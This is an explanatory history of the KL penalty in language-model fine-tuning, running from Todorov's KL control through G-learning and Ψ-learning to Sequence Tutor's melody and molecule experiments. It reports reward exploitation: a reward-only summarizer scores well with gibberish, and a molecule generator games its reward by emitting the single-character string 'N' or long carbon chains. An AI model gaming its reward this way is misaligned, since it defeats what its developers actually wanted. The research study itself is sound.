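# Where the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning came from, 2006 to 2019

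## Why fine-tuning on reward needs something to hold the model in place

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict existing text. In fine-tuning, they adjust it toward some further goal, often by scoring what it writes and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The KL penalty, used in fine-tuning, lowers the model's score as its probabilities move away from those of a frozen pretrained model, usually a copy of itself from before fine-tuning. The name comes from Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the idea comes from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory. By 2022 the penalty was a routine part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model on a score learned from people's preferences.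 Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that despite the penalty's popularity, its motivation remained obscure to many.

### From predicting tokens to earning reward

A sequence model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a model of melodies, a note. Given the tokens so far, the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the likeliest, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole sequence x is the product of the steps:

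p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the actual next token at each position in existing sequences. This teaches the network most of what makes its output look like language, such as spelling, grammar and which words go together. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the size of the effect using perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. A good model trained on one of the paper's data sets had a perplexity of 50, while an untrained one would be near 10,000, about the size of the vocabulary.

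They also described two shortcomings. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the network always continues from correct text during training but has to continue from its own words when it generates, so mistakes accumulate. The second is that the training objective differs from the metric used for evaluation. Researchers scored translations with BLEU and summaries with ROUGE, which count the short runs of words an output shares with a human-written reference. Neither metric is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training cannot optimize it directly.

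Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. Treat the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, the model as the policy π that chooses actions, and the score of the finished text as the reward r. The environment is trivial, since each new state is the old one with a token added. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, samples an output from π and compares its score with an estimate of the usual score. If the output scored higher, the algorithm makes its tokens more likely; if lower, less likely. It needs only one number per output and no derivative of the reward, so any method of scoring text can supply the reward. But nothing in the algorithm refers to the pretraining data. If training continues long enough, the model keeps its English only as far as it helps the score.

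### Reward training before the penalty

Researchers started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model because a random policy, choosing from some 10,000 words at each of 10 to 30 positions, almost never writes anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) noted in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that all previous attempts to optimise a task score directly in this kind of problem had begun from a likelihood-trained model. What happened to the pretrained behaviour afterwards varied from system to system.

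Ranzato and colleagues' algorithm, MIXER, gradually replaced the likelihood loss with REINFORCE. After ordinary pretraining, it applied REINFORCE to the last two or three tokens of each sequence and kept the likelihood loss for the rest. It then moved the boundary back in steps until REINFORCE covered the whole sequence. By the end of the schedule, no term in the objective held the model to its starting point. Scores rose on all three tasks: from 13.01 to 16.22 ROUGE-2 in writing headlines, from 17.74 to 20.73 BLEU in German-English translation, and from 27.8 to 29.16 BLEU in captioning images. But training on one metric may have hurt another. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the likelihood-trained model's 8.16, while a MIXER model trained on BLEU reached 9.32. Some trade-off is natural because ROUGE-2 measures recall and BLEU mostly precision, but the improvement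 was clearly specific to the metric chosen for training.

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, added a second network, the critic, which estimates for each possible next token the score that the finished output will get. The policy again began as a likelihood-trained model. They drew their training samples from a delayed copy of the policy to damp the feedback loop between the two networks. The copy slowly followed the policy, so it was not a fixed anchor. They also tried adding the likelihood gradient back in, with a weight of 0.1 on a spelling-correction task. On German-English translation with greedy decoding, BLEU was 25.82 with likelihood training, 27.27 with actor-critic training and 27.49 with both. Adding the likelihood gradient helped in every comparison they reported, but they did it mainly to solve a numerical problem,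 which was that the policy tended to become deterministic early and the gradient then vanished.

Elsewhere the mixture became a fixed part of the objective. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) trains a model to maximise expected reward plus 0.017 times the log-likelihood, again to stabilise training. The reward stage raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight English-French models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters gave the translations 4.46 before and 4.44 after, on a scale from 0 to 6. The team suggested several possible reasons, including the small sample of 500 sentences and a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. It left the reward stage out of its experiments on production data. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) still states as an assumption that adding likelihood to the reward objective stabilises training.

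Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used a mixed loss for a reason much closer to the one behind the later KL penalty. They argued that ROUGE measures overlap while a language model captures readability, so a likelihood term should keep summaries natural. They compared three versions of their model on CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Five raters, who did not know which version had written each summary, scored the summaries of 100 sampled articles from 1 to 10.

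| Training objective | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the highest ROUGE score but wrote the worst prose. One of its summaries trails off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scores 50.00, while the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article scores 41.58. This is reward exploitation, in which output that nobody wanted earns a high score. Adding a likelihood term fixed the problem but lowered ROUGE by about 1.3 points. Because that term ties the policy to a data set rather than to the pretrained model, it needs suitable reference texts throughout fine-tuning.

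Open-ended conversation has no single right answer to count overlaps with, so in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wrote a reward by hand and let two chatbots talk to each other. One part of the reward penalised remarks likely to draw a dull reply such as "I have no idea". Another penalised a speaker for repeating itself. The third part, which carried half the total weight, rewarded coherence. It included the log-probability of the reply under the frozen likelihood-trained model, divided by the reply's length. They added this part because ungrammatical or incoherent replies could otherwise earn a high reward. Judges preferred the resulting five-turn conversations 72% of the time and those of a strong baseline 12% of the time, but for single replies the figures were 40% and 36%. Some conversations still fell into loops in which the chatbots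 repeatedly asked each other's name and age.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) later wrote in *Sequence Tutor* that reinforcement learning had overwritten the pretrained policy in MIXER, in the actor-critic work and in the dialogue work by Li and colleagues. That is fair for MIXER but too strong for Li and colleagues, whose reward still used the pretrained model's probabilities. Their coherence term is an early log-prior reward, which amounts to one of the two terms in a KL penalty.

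### The penalised objective and its optimum

Write ρ for the frozen model, also called the prior or reference model. The KL divergence of π from ρ is the average, over outputs x sampled from π, of log π(x) minus log ρ(x):

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / ρ(x)]

The divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. It grows large when π often produces text that is very improbable under ρ, and becomes infinite if ρ gives that text zero probability, but it stays modest when π stops producing some of what ρ would produce. Likelihood training minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, from the data to the model, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the reference texts. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, a program can estimate KL(π, ρ) token by token on text that the policy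 has just written, without any reference text.

The KL-penalised objective, in the notation of Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, is

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π, ρ)

where E is the average over outputs from π, and the KL coefficient β is the price of one nat. To find the best π, write both terms as a single sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

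J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β log (π(x) / ρ(x))]

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (ρ(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The expression ρ(x) exp(r(x)/β) becomes a probability distribution after division by its total, Z = Σ ρ(x) exp(r(x)/β). Call that distribution π∗. Then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π∗)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π∗. So the optimum is π∗(x) ∝ ρ(x) exp(r(x)/β). Ziegler and colleagues stated this result without deriving it. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) contains a proof along these lines.

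Each output's probability under π∗ is its probability under ρ multiplied by exp(r/β), which grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The 2022 paper on Bayesian inference describes this as Bayes' rule, with ρ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π∗ as the posterior. An output with zero probability under ρ also has zero probability under π∗, however high its reward.

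Suppose that only three outputs are possible. The table gives their probabilities under ρ, their rewards, and the optimal policy under several objectives.

| | ρ | Reward | Reward alone | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL penalty, β = 2 | Log-prior reward, β = 1 | Log-prior reward, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 | 1 |
| Second output | 0.29 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
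| Third output | 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.34 | | 5 | 2.76 | 0.84 | 5 | 0 |
| KL from ρ, in nats | 0 | | 4.61 | 1.67 | 0.16 | 4.61 | 0.36 |

When β = 1, the factors exp(r) are 1, 2.72 and 148.4. Multiplying the prior probabilities by these factors gives 0.70, 0.79 and 1.48, and dividing by their total, 2.97, gives 0.24, 0.27 and 0.50 after rounding. When β = 2, the third output's factor falls from 148 to about 12, and the policy stays close to ρ.

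Maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the third output, because average reward is a weighted sum of fixed numbers and is highest when all the weight is on the largest. Korbak and colleagues, in the Bayesian paper, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from faults in the reward, since even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would drive the model to a single output. They concede that in translation or summarisation one good output may be all anyone wants, but reply that a full distribution also carries information about uncertainty, and that a model's single likeliest output is often poor. The counter-argument has some force for the early translation work, but much less where variety is part of the job, as in music or conversation.

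Whether the penalty also protects against a faulty reward depends on β. The third output might be gibberish that the scorer overrates, in which case a policy trained to the optimum at β = 1 produces gibberish half of the time. Raising β to 2 cuts that to 9%, but it would have the same effect if the output were an excellent sentence that ρ rarely produces.

### What a log-prior reward leaves out

The penalty splits into two parts:

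−β KL(π, ρ) = β E[log ρ(x)] + β H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. A log-prior reward keeps the log ρ part and drops the entropy. This again leaves a weighted sum of fixed numbers, r(x) + β log ρ(x), so the optimum again puts all the probability on a single output. The coefficient β determines which output that is, rather than blending reward with prior. At β = 1 the three totals are −0.36, −0.24 and 0.39, so the third output gets all the probability. At β = 2 they are −0.71, −1.48 and −4.21, so the first output does. The optimum changes from the third output to the first at β ≈ 1.18, and the second is not optimal at any β.

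Keeping only the entropy fails in another way. Norouzi and colleagues found that the optimum of that objective is proportional to exp(r/β), which is the earlier formula with a flat prior. In the example at β = 1, it puts 98% on the third output, even though ρ almost never produced it, because the formula no longer includes ρ. The entropy keeps the policy spread out, while log ρ keeps it near the language of the pretrained model.

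A log-prior reward with a high β pushes training toward the output that the pretrained model gives the highest probability, which is a poor result in dialogue. Li and colleagues started from the observation that likelihood-trained chatbots overuse replies like "I don't know". Their own system avoided this outcome, and the share of distinct word pairs in its replies was 0.041, compared with 0.015 for the likelihood-trained model. Its reward also had terms that discouraged dullness and repetition, and a finite training run need not reach the optimum.

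## KL control in optimal control theory

Optimal control theory is about steering a partly random system, such as a robot arm or a car on a hill, at the lowest total cost. A cost is a negative reward, so the problem is the same as in reinforcement learning, although a control engineer often has a model of the system, while a learning algorithm has only trials to learn from. Researchers used KL divergence as the cost of control, mainly because it made the optimum easy to compute.

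### Todorov's linear formulation

A Markov decision problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each step, and probabilities p(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The value function v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

The unknown v appears on both sides, and the minimum makes the equation nonlinear. General methods therefore start from a guess and improve it over many rounds.

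Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), removed the minimum by changing what counts as an action. The controller directly sets the probabilities of the next state, π(s′ | s), instead of picking "left" or "right" from a list. When the controller does nothing, the probabilities are ρ(s′ | s), which Todorov called the uncontrolled dynamics and wrote as p. The penalty at each step is q(s), an arbitrary function of the state, plus KL(π, ρ) at that state. Todorov described the second part as a payment. When the system moves to s′, the controller pays log [π(s′ | s) / ρ(s′ | s)], or receives money if that number is negative, and the KL divergence is the expected payment. A transition with zero probability under ρ stays impossible, so the controller cannot jump straight to the goal.

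The Bellman equation is now

v(s) = q(s) + min over π of Σ π(s′ | s) [log (π(s′ | s) / ρ(s′ | s)) + v(s′)]

Define z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is large where the remaining cost is small. Since v = −log z, the bracket becomes log [π / (ρz)], and the algebra is the same as for the one-step optimum, with z in place of exp(r/β). If G(s) is the total Σ ρ(s′ | s) z(s′), the best policy is

π∗(s′ | s) = ρ(s′ | s) z(s′) / G(s)

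The minimum is −log G(s), which leaves v(s) = q(s) − log G(s). Changing the signs and exponentiating gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ ρ(s′ | s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, so once the values at the goal states are known, all the others can be found by solving one set of linear equations. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, compared this computation to half a step of policy iteration, a standard method that solves a similar system in every round.

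The same paper gives an example with a coin. Heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and ρ is a fair coin. A controller could rule out heads altogether, but under the best policy the coin still lands heads with probability 0.27, because biasing it further would increase the KL penalty by more than it would reduce the expected cost.

In Todorov's discrete examples, ρ was usually a random walk that no one wanted to preserve. One application was finding shortest paths in a graph of 190,914 internet routers. Todorov set a penalty of 40 for every step taken away from the destination state, which made the KL penalty small by comparison, and rounding the answers down gave the exact path lengths. The program ran about five times faster than dynamic programming, the usual approach. The KL penalty served to make the equation linear, and the large step penalty kept it from affecting the answer.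 But in continuous problems, the KL penalty had a physical meaning. With Gaussian noise, the divergence reduces to the squared size of the control signal, a familiar measure of the energy used for steering.

### Control as probabilistic inference

Kappen, Gómez and Opper, in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009; journal version 2012), applied the same idea to whole trajectories. Let τ be a trajectory and C(τ) the sum of its state costs. The expected total cost, including the price of control, is

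Σ π(τ) log [π(τ) / (ρ(τ) exp(−C(τ)))]

This is the negative of the penalised objective for whole sequences, with −C as the reward and β = 1. The distribution π∗(τ) ∝ ρ(τ) exp(−C(τ)) therefore minimises it, and its minimum value is −log Z.

In the Bayesian reading, exp(−C(τ)) is the likelihood of an observation. A 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, makes this observation explicit by adding to each step a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(reward). Planning then means inferring which actions were probably taken, given that every variable is "yes".

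In practice, this made it possible to use approximate inference algorithms, which can handle problems too large for exact methods. Kappen and colleagues tested the approach on a hunting game in which one hunter can catch a hare, worth 2, but it takes two to catch a stag, worth 10. Under ρ, each hunter wanders at random on a grid. With two hunters, each went for a hare when the KL coefficient (which they wrote as λ) was 10, but they met at the stag when it was 0.1. An approximate method produced the same change of strategy with ten hunters on a grid of 400 squares, where exact computation was infeasible.

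Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, objected that the formula can specify behaviour that no controller can produce. Their counterexample is a single step in which the controller pushes an object and noise then scatters it. A fixed push shifts the average position without changing the scatter, and a random push increases the scatter, so no policy can achieve an optimal distribution that is narrower than the noise. Todorov had also acknowledged this restriction and called it a significant limitation.

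The objection is serious for robots but doesn't apply to text, because a language model can assign any probabilities to the next token, and the chosen token determines the next state without noise. The 2018 tutorial makes the same distinction: control is equivalent to exact inference when the dynamics are deterministic, and to an approximation called variational inference when they are random. In a random environment, assuming success makes lucky accidents look more likely as well as good choices, but a controller can control only the choices.

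### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B, and ρ gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each at both steps. The sequence BB has a reward of 2, the other three sequences have a reward of 0, and β = 1.

We start with whole sequences, each of which has a prior probability of 0.25. The factor exp(r) is 7.39 for BB and 1 for each of the other three, so the probability of BB rises to 7.39 / 10.39, or about 0.71, and that of each other sequence falls to about 0.10.

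A language model chooses one token at a time, and the first token earns no reward of its own. Todorov's equation is therefore solved backwards from the finished sequences. The z of a finished sequence is exp(r), and the z of an unfinished one is the average of z over its continuations, weighted by ρ. After A, both continuations have z = 1, so z(A) = 1. After B, z(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7.39 = 4.19. Before any token, z = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4.19 = 2.60. The optimal probability of each token is its prior probability multiplied by z after the token and divided by z before it.

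| Tokens so far | z | Probability of A next | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 4.19 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The policy generates BB with probability 0.81 × 0.88, or about 0.71, which matches the calculation for whole sequences. The match is exact for any number of tokens because z(B) multiplies the first probability and divides the second, so it cancels. This leaves the prior probability of the sequence times exp(r), divided by Z, the value of z at the start.

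The later reward affects the choice of the first token. The optimal policy favors B from the start because log z(B) = 1.43, while log z(A) = 0. A policy based only on the reward for the current token would leave the first choice at 0.5 and write BB 44% of the time. The value 1.43 is more than the average reward of 1 that ρ would earn after B, but less than the full 2 because making the second B more likely incurs a KL penalty. After an initial A, no further reward is available, so the policy returns to the prior and incurs no further penalty. Over both tokens, the policy earns an average reward of 1.42 with a divergence of 0.47 nats, and the difference is log Z, or 0.95.

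With a real vocabulary no program can list every continuation, so it has to estimate these values from samples.

### Ψ-learning and G-learning

The standard algorithm for such estimates is Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) toward the cost just incurred plus the lowest Q in the next state. Two algorithms added a prior over actions to this update, and *Sequence Tutor* adapted both to recurrent networks.

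Fox, Pakman and Tishby, in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), wanted to correct a bias. Early estimates are noisy, and the lowest of several noisy numbers is usually one that chance has pushed too low. Q-learning therefore begins with estimates that are too optimistic and spends a long time unlearning them. Their G-learning replaces the minimum with a soft minimum:

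−β log Σ ρ(a′ | s′) exp(−G(s′, a′) / β)

This is close to a plain average over actions drawn from ρ when β is high, and to the ordinary minimum when β is near zero. Fox and colleagues used β for the reciprocal of the coefficient here. They raised their β steadily during training, so the divergence penalty fell toward zero and G-learning gradually turned into Q-learning.

They tested G-learning on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles, averaging results over 100 runs of 250,000 updates each. When the costs were noisy, it had less bias, smaller errors and better policies than Q-learning and the other algorithms they compared, including Ψ-learning. In another test, the shortest path ran along the edge of a cliff. Following that path safely means almost never stepping towards the cliff, which requires a large divergence from a uniform prior, so early in training G-learning favoured routes farther from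 the edge.

The prior was uniform in all these experiments. Fox and colleagues recognized that a prior could encode knowledge, for example by making a move into a wall unlikely without forbidding it. They also warned that a wrong prior could slow learning, and advised choosing one that represents everything known about the problem and nothing more.

Rawlik and colleagues presented Ψ-learning in their 2010 report. Each round solves a KL-penalised problem with the previous round's policy as the prior. In the report they only conjectured that this process reaches the best policy for the original costs without the KL penalty. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (2012), they proved it for problems of fixed length, provided that the first policy gives every action some probability.

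Their work also contains an early form of the log-prior reward. They showed that if the policy has to be deterministic, minimising their divergence is the same as solving an ordinary control problem with −log ρ(a | s) added to the cost. A deterministic policy has no entropy, so only the −log ρ term of the penalty remains.

### Fixed priors and moving priors

In the two-token example, the result depends heavily on whether the prior moves. With ρ fixed, BB has probability 0.71 at the optimum, and further training does not change that. If each new policy becomes the prior for the next round, the factors multiply. After two rounds the weight on BB is exp(4) and its probability is 0.95, and after three it is 0.99. The penalty is equally strict in each round, but overall it only slows the policy's approach to the unpenalised optimum.

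Many reinforcement learning algorithms use KL divergence in this second way. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) limits how far each new policy can move from the data just collected, which normally came from the previous policy. The limit is meant to prevent a loss of information. An algorithm that jumps to the best action seen so far stops exploring, and may dismiss a state in which it has tried only bad actions. The update multiplies the old policy by an exponential of each action's estimated advantage, much as π∗ multiplies ρ by exp(r/β), except that the algorithm computes the coefficient from the limit on divergence. The results still depended on the starting policy. In simulated robot table tennis, a policy that began with a success rate of about 24% stopped improving at about 39%, while better starting policies led to rates of up to 59%.

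In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), Schulman, Levine and colleagues used a similar limit for a different reason. Their algorithm estimates how good a new policy would be from the states that the old one visited, and the estimate becomes unreliable as the two policies diverge. They proved that the true performance is at least the estimate minus a constant times the largest divergence at any state, so a policy that raises this lower bound cannot be worse than the old one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is 39,600 times the largest advantage of any action, which is too large to be practical, so they set a fixed limit on the average divergence instead. They measured this divergence as KL(π_old, π), with the old policy first, the reverse of the order in the KL penalty.

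Neither method limits how far a policy moves in total, since many small steps can take it anywhere. A KL penalty toward a fixed prior, with a constant β, does restrain the total distance. A training run can combine the two approaches by limiting each step and also penalizing distance from the starting model.

Fox and colleagues also contrasted their fixed prior with the changing one in relative entropy policy search. But they phased out the penalty during training, so G-learning, like Ψ-learning, was designed to reach the same optimum as without a penalty. Todorov kept the penalty in the final objective, as did Kappen and colleagues, and their priors described random movement or the physics of a system. Neither these two methods nor G-learning and Ψ-learning used a model trained on human-made data as the prior. Jaques and colleagues did, using a network trained on existing melodies, and they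 kept the penalty in place to preserve what the network had learned.

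## Sequence Tutor: music and molecules, 2016 to 2017

In the summer of 2016, Natasha Jaques interned at Magenta, a Google Brain team that trained neural networks to compose melodies. The team's networks often repeated a single note many times, and their tunes lacked overall structure. On 9 November, Jaques and three co-authors published a remedy called RL Tuner in a paper and a blog post. An expanded version by six authors, *Sequence Tutor*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2017.

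RL Tuner rewards a pretrained network for following rules of music theory and adds a log-prior reward from a frozen copy of the same network. In the Magenta post, Jaques wrote that the log-prior reward lets the model retain the note probabilities it learned from real songs and discourages simple tunes that exploit the rules.

The work included the KL-control derivation from the start, but at first in a supporting role. The post presents the log-prior reward as the main method. In a passage for mathematically inclined readers, Jaques explains that the paper relates this method to optimal control, but that the two do not match exactly because the method lacks the entropy term, so the team also implemented Ψ-learning and G-learning. By 2017 the emphasis had reversed. KL control was in the subtitle, and Jaques and colleagues described the log-prior reward as the "simplest and most naïve" way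 to use the prior. The melody experiment hardly changed, with identical figures for repeated notes, key and motifs. The main addition was an experiment with molecules.

### One network, three copies

Jaques and colleagues started with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from each step to the next. They trained it by maximum likelihood on melodies extracted from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a digital format that records notes rather than sound. At each step the network chose among 38 actions, mostly notes, but also one for ending a note and one for letting it continue. It predicted the next action correctly 92% of the time on validation data.

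They used the trained weights for three networks. Reinforcement learning changes only the Q-network directly. For each possible next note, the Q-network estimates the total reward that will follow, and these estimates determine which notes the model plays. The target network is a delayed copy that moves 1% of the way toward the Q-network at each update. It supplies the estimates of future reward used in training, so updating the Q-network does not immediately shift the values it is trained to match. The third network, the Reward RNN, never changes. It is the prior ρ, used only to compute the probability the original LSTM would assign to each note.

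### Three algorithms for one objective

The paper writes the objective as

E[r(x)] / c − KL(π, ρ)

Multiplying the objective by c gives E[r(x)] − c KL(π, ρ), which has the same best policy. So c is the KL coefficient β, and the optimal policy is proportional to ρ(x) exp(r(x)/c). Raising c keeps the policy closer to the prior, and Jaques and colleagues confirmed that a higher c gave melodies with a higher average log-probability under ρ.

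All three algorithms use the same training loop. The model plays notes and stores each step in a buffer. The program then draws a random batch of stored steps, computes a training target y for each one, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and y. The algorithms differ in how they compute y and how they turn the estimates into a policy.

The log-prior version is ordinary Q-learning with a modified reward:

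y = log ρ(a | s) + r(s, a)/c + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the melody so far, a is the note just played, s′ is the melody with that note added, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Taking the maximum means assuming that the model will always play the highest-valued note from then on. The resulting optimal policy is deterministic, so it would produce the same melody every time from the same opening. To avoid this, the team generated melodies by sampling each note with probability proportional to exp(Q).

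Generalised Ψ-learning includes the entropy term, so the value of the next state is the highest achievable sum of average Ψ and entropy. By the same algebra as for the one-step optimum, that sum is the logarithm of a total:

y = log ρ(a | s) + r(s, a)/c + γ log Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

The policy is π(a | s) ∝ exp Ψ(s, a). This version keeps the prior ρ fixed, whereas the original Ψ-learning updated it every round.

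G-learning takes log ρ out of the quantity that the network has to learn. Substituting Ψ = log ρ + G gives

y = r(s, a)/c + γ log Σ ρ(a′ | s′) exp G(s′, a′)

and the policy becomes π(a | s) ∝ ρ(a | s) exp G(s, a). The network now learns only the correction to the prior, and the program multiplies the two together whenever it chooses a note. Since this is a change of variables, Ψ-learning and G-learning have the same optimum. Any difference between their results must come from training.

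The log-prior version may differ little from the other two in practice, as the earlier two-token example shows. Only the sequence BB earns a reward in that example. With c = 1 and no discounting, the optimal Ψ-learning and G-learning policies both produce BB with probability 0.71. A deterministic policy from Q-learning would produce BB every time, but sampling in proportion to exp(Q) gives B a probability of 0.88 at each step, and so gives BB a probability of 0.78. The sampling rule therefore restores most of the randomness that the training objective left out.

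The experiments also depart from the theory by discounting future rewards. For melodies the team set γ = 0.5, so a reward four notes later counts for one sixteenth of its value. In the two-token example, this setting lowers the probability of BB under Ψ-learning from 0.71 to 0.59, because the choice of the first token depends less on later reward. With this discount, the policy no longer matches ρ exp(r/c) over whole sequences, although training still balances reward against the prior at each note.

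### The melody experiment

Jaques and colleagues took their rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. The rules rewarded a melody for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), following a large leap with movement in the other direction, and playing and repeating motifs. A motif was a bar with at least three different notes. The largest penalty was −100 for each excessively repeated note, which generally meant more than four in a row. A melody whose highest or lowest note occurred only once earned 3 points, awarded only at the end.

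They replicated the results for several values of c and reported those for c = 0.5, which they found most musically pleasing. At that setting, a penalty of 100 points lowers the log of a note's weight by 200, which makes excessive repetition almost impossible at the optimum, even though it is highly probable under the prior. The table gives results from 100,000 melodies per model.

| | Original LSTM | Log-prior reward (Q) | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
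|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps followed by a resolution | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |

All three algorithms eliminated excessive repetition and greatly increased the use of motifs, but the results for unique highest notes got worse. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to the small reward. The discount factor may also have contributed, since it reduces a final bonus of 3 to about 0.003 ten notes before the end of a melody.

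G-learning did much worse than Ψ-learning on several rules, although the two have the same optimum. Jaques and colleagues suggested that the G model had traded some adherence to the rules for a higher probability under the prior. They also heard repeated notes in its melodies, and thought these likely came from mixing the prior, which strongly favours repetition, directly into the policy. The starting weights may have strengthened the prior's influence further. Because the network starts from the LSTM's weights, its output begins as log ρ, up to a constant. This suits Ψ-learning, whose initial policy is then ρ. In G-learning the program multiplies by ρ again, so the initial policy is proportional to ρ². Training should remove the extra factor of ρ, but it may not have finished doing so.

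To test whether the models had kept what they learned from songs, the team also trained a model on the music rules alone. The Reward RNN gave this model's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. All three models trained with the prior scored higher, even after three million training steps, and G-learning scored highest. This is direct evidence that reward training moves a model away from its pretraining data and that a term containing log ρ limits how far it moves.

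Jaques and colleagues described the reward-only model as essentially random with respect to the Reward RNN, since 0.026 is about 1/38. The comparison is loose because playing all 38 actions at random would score −3.64 only if the Reward RNN also assigned them equal probability. The more confident its predictions, the lower random play would score, so the reward-only model may have kept more musical structure than the figure suggests. The average log-probability is also only one part of the KL divergence. The other part is the model's entropy, which the paper does not report, and without it a model could score well by repeating a single likely note.

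### What listeners preferred

Better scores on hand-written rules do not guarantee better music, so Jaques and colleagues recruited listeners on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each listener heard two randomly chosen melodies and judged which was better. The team collected 192 ratings covering the original LSTM and the three models trained with the prior. Listeners preferred all three to the original (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred the Q and Ψ models to the G model, but had no significant preference between Q and Ψ.

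The study is evidence that the whole procedure improved on the original network, but not that the prior was responsible, because listeners never heard the reward-only model. That model had moved furthest from real songs, but its melodies also followed the rules, so it is unclear whether they sounded worse. Comparing the three trained models that listeners did hear doesn't show that the prior helped either, since the G model stayed closest to the prior by average log-probability and received the lowest ratings.

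The study also does not show a benefit from the entropy term, which Ψ-learning includes and the log-prior version omits. The two did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good, because each of the six pairs of models received only 32 of the 192 ratings if they were divided evenly. The Q model's melodies also came from sampling rather than from its deterministic policy, so listeners compared two random policies that were probably quite similar.

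### Molecules and their exploits

The second experiment used SMILES, a notation for representing molecules as strings of characters. Amphetamine, for example, is CC(N)Cc1ccccc1. The digits mark where a ring opens and closes, so one misplaced character can make the string invalid. Jaques and colleagues trained an LSTM on such strings, and only about a third of its output was valid.

The team rewarded validity and three measures of a molecule's usefulness. LogP measures how a substance divides between water and an oily solvent, QED is an overall score for resemblance to known drugs, and a synthetic accessibility score estimates how hard the molecule would be to make. Following earlier work, they penalised carbon rings with more than six atoms from the start. The model then exploited the reward in two other ways. It repeatedly produced the one-character string N, which represents ammonia, or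 long rows of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. The team added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for runs of carbon longer than any in that data.

With these penalties and c = 2.85, 100,000 samples from each model gave the following results.

| | Original LSTM | Sequence Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 30.3% | 35.8% |
| Mean logP | 2.07 | 4.21 |
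| Mean QED | 0.678 | 0.417 |
| Mean penalty for difficult synthesis | −2.77 | −1.79 |
| Mean penalty for large rings | −0.096 | −0.001 |

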